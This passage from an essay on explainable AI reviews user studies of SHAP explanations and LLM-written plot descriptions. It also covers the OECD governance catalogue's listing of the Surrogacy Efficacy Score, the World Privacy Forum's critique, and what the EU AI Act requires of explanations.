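In the second, better-designed experiment, 57 participants, mostly graduate and doctoral students, judged whether a model had correctly predicted the mathematics results of Portuguese pupils. One group saw SHAP values only for the first set of pupils and the other only for the second set, so every case appeared both with and without an explanation, but nobody saw the same case twice. The model used 13 features instead of five, which should have made SHAP more useful for directing attention to the important ones.

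SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy or effort, but this experiment can't rule out a large effect on accuracy. When an explanation neither agrees nor disagrees with people's intuitions, someone who would be right 60 per cent of the time without SHAP might be right anywhere from about 42 to 80 per cent of the time with it, according to the 95 per cent interval. The researchers also measured speed but could draw no conclusion because the data did not suit their statistical model.

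The explanations did change what people considered. For one pupil, only 2 of 20 people without SHAP mentioned the number of absences when giving their reasons, compared with 11 of 29 who saw that it had a large SHAP value. Five of the fourteen cases examined showed such shifts. In the first experiment, some students also used SHAP to question the model's confidence. One group found it odd that a capital gain had lowered a person's predicted chance of a high income, which also happens in the SHAP documentation's waterfall plot.

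This didn't lead to better decisions because SHAP values show what moved the model's prediction, not whether the prediction is true. Suppose two people have the same age, education and working hours, but one earns 80,000 dollars and the other 30,000. The model gives both the same prediction and SHAP gives both the same explanation, so nobody can tell from the SHAP bars which prediction is wrong.

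An analyst needs other information to do that, and these students had only general knowledge. A bank's fraud analyst could telephone the customer, and SHAP might help her decide what to ask. The experiments are good evidence that SHAP values alone add little to a list of features and a confidence score, but they don't show whether SHAP would help an analyst who can investigate further. Participants also didn't rate how well they understood the explanations, so we can't tell whether those who felt they understood SHAP best made the best decisions.

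### Adding text to the plots

One response to confusing SHAP plots is to have a language model describe them in words. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, December 2025) introduced a Python package that does this. The package sends SHAP values and plots to an OpenAI model, along with descriptions of the features and the purpose of the prediction. The developer can choose the explanation's language and whether it is written for a general reader or an expert.

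Dwiyanti and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five laypeople and two doctors rated three versions from 1 to 5 on how understandable they were:

| Explanation | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP plots only | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Plots with general text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Plots with text adapted to the context | 3.28 | 4.20 |

The rise among laypeople is large, and some of them particularly valued reading the text in their own language. The doctors saw less difference between the two kinds of text and wanted concise text. The experiment had only seven participants, and Dwiyanti and colleagues rightly call it preliminary.

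The laypeople's confidence that they understood the model's reasoning rose even more, from 1.6 with the plots alone to 3.8 with the adapted text. Nobody tested whether this confidence was justified, and there is reason to doubt it. The text for one patient says that a high level of the liver enzyme GGT may be due to alcohol use. This is medical background rather than information about the model, which had no data on drinking. A reader could easily mistake such background for an explanation of how the model works.

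The text may also be wrong. During development, the language model sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the individual patient. Dwiyanti and colleagues added instructions to prevent this, but if such a mistake got through, a patient would probably find the text just as clear. A simple test would be to give one group the plots and another the plots with text, then ask both groups what the prediction model's starting value was and which blood test raised the patient's risk most.

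### Scoring explanations by satisfaction alone

A company that scored explanations only by asking users how satisfied they were could give an explanation credit for a benefit it hardly provides, as the French experiment shows. The transparent model and the Shapley chart both made people feel more able to improve their application than they did without an explanation. The Shapley chart raised felt ability by 56 per cent as much as the transparent model did, but raised the tested score by only 7 per cent as much.

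Such a score might even reward an explanation that made people do worse on a test, and the company wouldn't notice if it never tested anyone. With the counterfactual statements, people felt more able to predict the algorithm's other decisions than they did with no explanation, but their test scores fell from 0.78 to 0.56. John-Mathews suggests that the statements drew attention to the loan's amount and duration and away from everything else. Both changes have a $p$ of 0.02, but the experiment makes eighteen such comparisons, so someone should repeat it before relying on this result.

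A satisfaction score also depends on who answers. In the Vienna thesis, after adjusting for other differences, having at least a master's degree raised felt understanding by almost as much as switching from the surrogate tree to Embedded SHAP. A company's score could therefore rise from one year to the next because the users it surveyed were better educated, even if the explanations stayed the same.

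The wording of the question matters too. The 15 people who compared SHAP with a surrogate tree felt they understood SHAP better, with an average rating of 3.73 for SHAP and 3.13 for the tree. But when Wetzel asked which was more useful, 7 chose the tree and 5 chose SHAP. Combining the two opinions into one satisfaction score would hide this disagreement.

Developers trying to raise the score might use friendlier wording or leave out warnings about what the explanation can't show. A warning that a SHAP bar doesn't show applicants what to change may well make them less satisfied, but it could stop them from reapplying with a worse request.

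### Why it is still worth asking people

A test covers only what its designers thought to ask. Open questions can add to it, as State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) show in *The explanation dialogues*. They studied how legal experts judged explanations of refused loans under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data-protection law. The law includes a right to contest certain decisions that a computer makes without human involvement.

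Of about thirty invited experts, nine completed the questionnaire and six gave interviews. Questionnaire respondents took the role of a bank's legal consultant. All nine judged a SHAP plot of the whole model, and eight judged SHAP plots for a single applicant. The other explanations showed what would have to change for the applicant to get the loan.

The experts generally found the plot for the whole model unhelpful. They wanted to know about the applicant's own case, the data used to train the model and the final risk percentage. One suspected the plot was misleading because it seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a checking account would make approval more likely. A quiz about the plot would not have revealed these gaps, because an applicant could answer every question correctly and still not know why the bank had refused her.

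The experts were evenly split on whether an applicant could use the SHAP plots for their own case to contest the bank's decision, and most doubted that the plots could show whether the decision was lawful and fair. Their answers hardly changed when the bank had refused someone who would have been a good customer. Like the students judging alerts, they were looking at explanations of what the model had done, which can look much the same whether the model was right or wrong.

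These judgements don't show what applicants would understand. The experts were partly guessing on behalf of an average customer, and State and colleagues did not test whether the experts themselves had read the plots correctly. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, so the split in opinion is weak evidence about lawyers in general. The complaints are still useful, because a developer can check directly whether the risk percentage is missing.

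One expert thought that applicants could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, since it would at least show them where to inquire further. If so, an explanation could serve a legal purpose even if readers did badly on a comprehension test. Their feelings about it would still matter, because applicants may give up if they find a chart hopelessly confusing, or see no reason to object if they feel sure it proves the bank right.

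Asking people is also the only way to find out whether they are overconfident. Without the ratings, the French experiment would have shown only that the Shapley chart didn't help people improve their applications, not that they believed it did. That false belief is the more dangerous result, because people who know they are missing something can ask for help.

To identify overconfident readers, researchers need to compare each person's rating with the same person's answers. Suppose that 70 of 100 readers say they understand an explanation and 50 pass a test on it. If all 50 who passed are among the 70, then 20 people are overconfident and nobody is underconfident. If only 20 of those who passed said they understood, then 50 people are overconfident and 30 are underconfident. The average rating and test score are the same in both cases, but in the second, most of the people who say they understand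 are wrong.

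## Explanation scores in governance catalogues

Officials and auditors who need to check an AI system can look for a measure in a public catalogue. One of the largest, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, lists SHAP, LIME and the Surrogacy Efficacy Score together as metrics, although SHAP and LIME produce explanations rather than scores.

The OECD's entry for the score describes a decision tree trained to imitate a black-box model's predictions. It refers readers to another website for the formula and doesn't specify the tree's depth or whether a high value is good or bad. Munoz and colleagues changed the formula for regression in the second version of their paper and dropped the score in the third, so two auditors who start from the same entry could calculate different quantities.

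According to a disclaimer below the entry, the OECD and its member countries do not vet or endorse anything in the catalogue. But on a page with the same disclaimer, the OECD writes that its Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity". Perhaps the Secretariat checks the descriptions without testing whether the metrics work, but the OECD doesn't explain the discrepancy there.

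Anyone can submit a metric to the OECD's catalogue. The OECD also finds metrics automatically in a database of research papers and uses ChatGPT to fill in some fields, such as which of its AI principles a metric serves. A listing is therefore evidence that somebody proposed the metric, but not that it measures what its name suggests.

Companies may still present a listing as a mark of quality. Holistic AI, where three of the score's four authors worked, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products, including a governance platform and bias audits, and called them "approved tools". A buyer who read the announcement but not the disclaimer could easily think that the OECD had tested the products.

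### Two meanings of "surrogate"

The entry for the Surrogacy Efficacy Score includes a short text on the score's relevance to trustworthy AI. According to this text, the score evaluates "surrogate signals relative to true outcomes" and the validity of "surrogate endpoints". The published definition uses "surrogate" differently, to mean a tree that imitates a model.

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of an outcome that is slower or harder to observe. In a medical trial, researchers may measure blood pressure because strokes take years to occur. To know whether blood pressure is a good substitute, they have to check whether patients whose pressure falls have fewer strokes. The Surrogacy Efficacy Score compares the tree's predictions with the model's, not with what happened afterwards, so it does not include this kind of check.

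A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans, but somebody has swapped the labels for "repaid" and "defaulted". The model learns to predict that anyone earning more than 30,000 pounds will default and that everyone else will repay. A tree can reproduce this with one question about income. These are the results for 100 borrowers:

| Borrowers | Model's prediction | Tree's prediction | Repaid | Defaulted |
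|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 earning more than 30,000 | Default | Default | 54 | 6 |
| 40 earning 30,000 or less | Repay | Repay | 10 | 30 |

The tree's predictions match the model's for all 100 borrowers, so the score is a perfect 1. But the model is correct for only 16 of them (the 6 high earners who defaulted and the 10 low earners who repaid). If the bank corrects the labels and retrains the model, the model will be correct for 84 borrowers, and the score will still be 1.

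Performance degradation, one of the measures that replaced the score, does use true outcomes, but it wouldn't expose the mistake either. It compares the tree's accuracy with the model's, and these are equal before and after the correction, so the degradation is 0 each time. To find the mistake, the auditor has to look at the model's own accuracy.

The relevance text also presents the score as a way to detect unreliable models and overfitting, where a model memorizes quirks of its training data. An overfitted model may well be hard for a small tree to imitate, so a low score could be a hint of overfitting. But a simple linear model can also get a low score, and the model with swapped labels gets a perfect score.

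The origin of this text is unclear. A September 2025 copy of the OECD's entry, at a different address, doesn't contain it, so the OECD may have added it later. Whoever or whatever wrote it seems to have taken "surrogate" in its medical sense. An auditor who relied on the text could report the score as evidence that a model is robust.

### The World Privacy Forum's review

Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined catalogues and guidance of this kind in *Risky Analysis*, a December 2023 report from the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. They looked at more than 30 documents, software packages and programmes from governments and international organizations, 18 of which met their definition of an AI governance tool. Of those 18, 7 (about 38 per cent) mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three methods that Kaye and Dixon considered problematic: SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule.

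The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 US guidelines on hiring. If an employer hires 50 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's. Because this is below four-fifths, it generally counts as evidence of discrimination. US officials treat the rule only as a first check. Kaye and Dixon object that developers have built the 80 per cent threshold into fairness software, which people then use outside hiring and outside the United States.

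In an interview in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), Kaye described the 38 per cent as containing "faulty AI fixes". The review uses the words "off-label, unsuitable, or out-of-context", borrowing "off-label" from the practice of prescribing a drug for a condition it wasn't approved to treat. The analogy fits the four-fifths rule better than SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee designed to explain machine-learning models.

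The 38 per cent figure includes tools that merely mention one of these methods. Chile's standard terms for buying AI systems are among the seven because they mention that LIME could serve as an explanation tool. The US Government Accountability Office's framework is included because it cites IBM's AI Fairness 360, a software package with one method based on the four-fifths threshold. Singapore's AI Verify is a stronger case, since the software itself uses SHAP. The figure therefore shows how widely these methods had spread, but not how many tools gave wrong results.

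The OECD's catalogue counts as one of the seven tools. Kaye and Dixon list 15 entries in it that use or mention the three methods, and 12 of these concern SHAP, LIME or related techniques. The 12 include Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, which the OECD describes as ways to value training data. Both use Shapley's formula to estimate how much each training example is worth, so objections to SHAP as an explanation of predictions don't automatically apply to them. Neither the Surrogacy Efficacy Score nor ELI5 is among the 15.

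### The objections to SHAP and LIME

Kaye and Dixon's main technical objection is that SHAP and LIME approximate complicated models with simple linear ones and can therefore mislead, for example when features interact. They add that LIME's explanations change from one run to the next, and cite an attack that fooled both methods. The attack is similar to the deceptive models on which Rawal and colleagues tested AXE.

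Another objection is that an analyst decides which features count as players in Shapley's game. An analyst who lists yearly and monthly income separately instead of together, for instance, could move income from first place to third in a SHAP plot without changing the model.

The objection most relevant to ease of understanding comes from a survey of data scientists who used SHAP-based tools. Many could not accurately describe what the SHAP values meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. Without guidance, officials who find SHAP in a government catalogue are unlikely to understand it better than these specialists did.

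None of this shows that governments should remove SHAP and LIME from their catalogues. Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that researchers disagree about how well the methods work, and Singapore's financial regulator had already warned, when it mentioned them, that they may introduce bias. Adding a warning like that, with an example of a question SHAP can't be used to answer, would probably help an official more than deleting the entry.

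### The OECD's reply

According to *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organization knew of the concerns and agreed with them. She said it could not vet every tool and did not endorse or recommend any. It was working on a way for people to report problems with an entry.

Dixon, who had helped create the catalogue, told VentureBeat in *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* that the OECD had shown it was willing to work on improvements. She said a concentrated effort could meaningfully improve such tools within six months.

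Nearly two years later, in November 2025, the OECD's list still included SHAP, LIME and the Surrogacy Efficacy Score under the same disclaimer. It is unclear whether the promised way to report problems ever appeared. The full entries for SHAP and LIME may also have gained warnings that the list's short summaries wouldn't show. The only visible change to the Surrogacy Efficacy Score entry is the relevance text, which makes the entry longer and less accurate.

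A reporting system would help with errors like this, because anyone who compared the text with the published definition could report the mismatch. It would help less with missing evidence, because people can't report a failed comprehension test if nobody has run one.

### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations using them (for a loan model, the bank and its staff) to interpret the output and use it properly.

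Article 86 gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Neither article requires a numerical score for explanations, but Article 15 requires developers to state a system's accuracy and the metrics they used. A bank couldn't satisfy Article 86 by telling a refused applicant that its model has a Surrogacy Efficacy Score of 0.93, because the number is the same for every applicant and doesn't explain her refusal. A SHAP plot concerns her own case, but the legal experts State and colleagues consulted were split on whether it would help her contest the decision.

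The high-risk duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it is less certain when applicants can begin to rely on it.

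Technical standards could still introduce a score, because developers can use them to show that they comply with the Act. ISO/IEC TR 24028, an international technical report from 2020, already recommends considering how to measure the quality of explanations. But technical reports like this give guidance and don't set requirements.

### The case for a reliable metric

Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that regulators need a measure of how easily explanations can be understood, because without one an auditor has no firm basis for rejecting a poor explanation. A company can hand over any SHAP plot and claim that it has explained its model. Explanations then risk becoming a formality, a reasonable concern given how many people misread SHAP plots.

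They are equally worried about bad metrics. A company can adjust an evaluation's settings until the result looks good, or design explanations that score well without reflecting the model. They therefore want metrics that nobody can manipulate through such settings, and that are transparent, practical to run on large models and suited to the field where they are used.

A rule against changing the settings makes a score harder to manipulate but doesn't make it a better measure of understanding. For example, if a regulator fixed the tree's depth for the Surrogacy Efficacy Score, companies couldn't raise their scores by using a deeper tree, but models that resemble trees would still score higher.

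Seth and Sankarapu also discuss the views that no single metric can suit both medical imaging and financial auditing, and that experts' judgement is indispensable. As a compromise, they favour a few common benchmarks, such as fidelity and robustness, with additional measures for each field. They argue for developing a metric but don't propose one, so the paper isn't evidence that one would work.

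An earlier analysis is more specific about what the law would need. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, studied the AI Act when it was still a proposal. They concluded that explanations would have two purposes under it: helping the people who operate a system to use it correctly, and letting companies and authorities check that it complies with the law. From this they derived four requirements for a metric. It should

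- help assess risks to people's rights,
- work for every kind of AI system the law covers,
- adapt to the needs of different readers, and
- be open to inspection and give reproducible results.

The Surrogacy Efficacy Score does fairly well on the second and fourth requirements. Analysts can compute it for many kinds of model and repeat the calculation if they have the formula and the data. It fails the other two because it doesn't change with the reader and treats a wrongly refused loan like any other prediction.

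Sovrano and colleagues judge that tests with people can adapt to different readers and work with any model, but are expensive and hard to reproduce. The family of metrics that does best in their comparison measures how well a text answers relevant questions. The only example in this family is a metric that two of the researchers had already proposed, so an independent comparison would be useful. They also call their analysis qualitative and recommend testing the metrics on a common benchmark.

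### What an auditor should see beside the score

Kaye and Dixon recommend that every governance tool come with the developer's name, the release date, the results of any validation, the contexts in which people should and shouldn't use it, and a statement of who paid for it. An auditor who receives an explanation score needs some further details. Here they are for the agreement of 0.931 that Munoz and colleagues report for a logistic regression on the Adult income data:

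| Detail | For the score of 0.931 |
|---|---|
| Surrogate | A decision tree of depth three |
| Baseline | About 0.80 for a tree that labels everyone a low earner |
| Data | Adult income records, about 24 per cent of them from high earners |
| Intended reader | Plays no part in the calculation |
| Test with people | None |

The baseline is easy to obtain, because the auditor only needs to know how often the model gives its most common label. She should also ask for agreement within each class, especially among refused applicants, who are most likely to ask for an explanation.

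The auditor needs to know whether the developer tested the tree on records kept out of its training, and whether those records resemble those of the people the system now judges. The auditor also needs the software version, because Holistic AI's library has used two definitions of fidelity for regression with opposite ideal values.

A test with people should suit the explanation's intended readers. If the bank shows refused applicants a SHAP plot, it should test that plot, not the surrogate tree, on people like those applicants. The auditor should see the questions, the share of correct answers and the results of a group that got no explanation. Without such a test, she can still report how closely the tree matches the model, but she has no basis for certifying that applicants understand their refusals.
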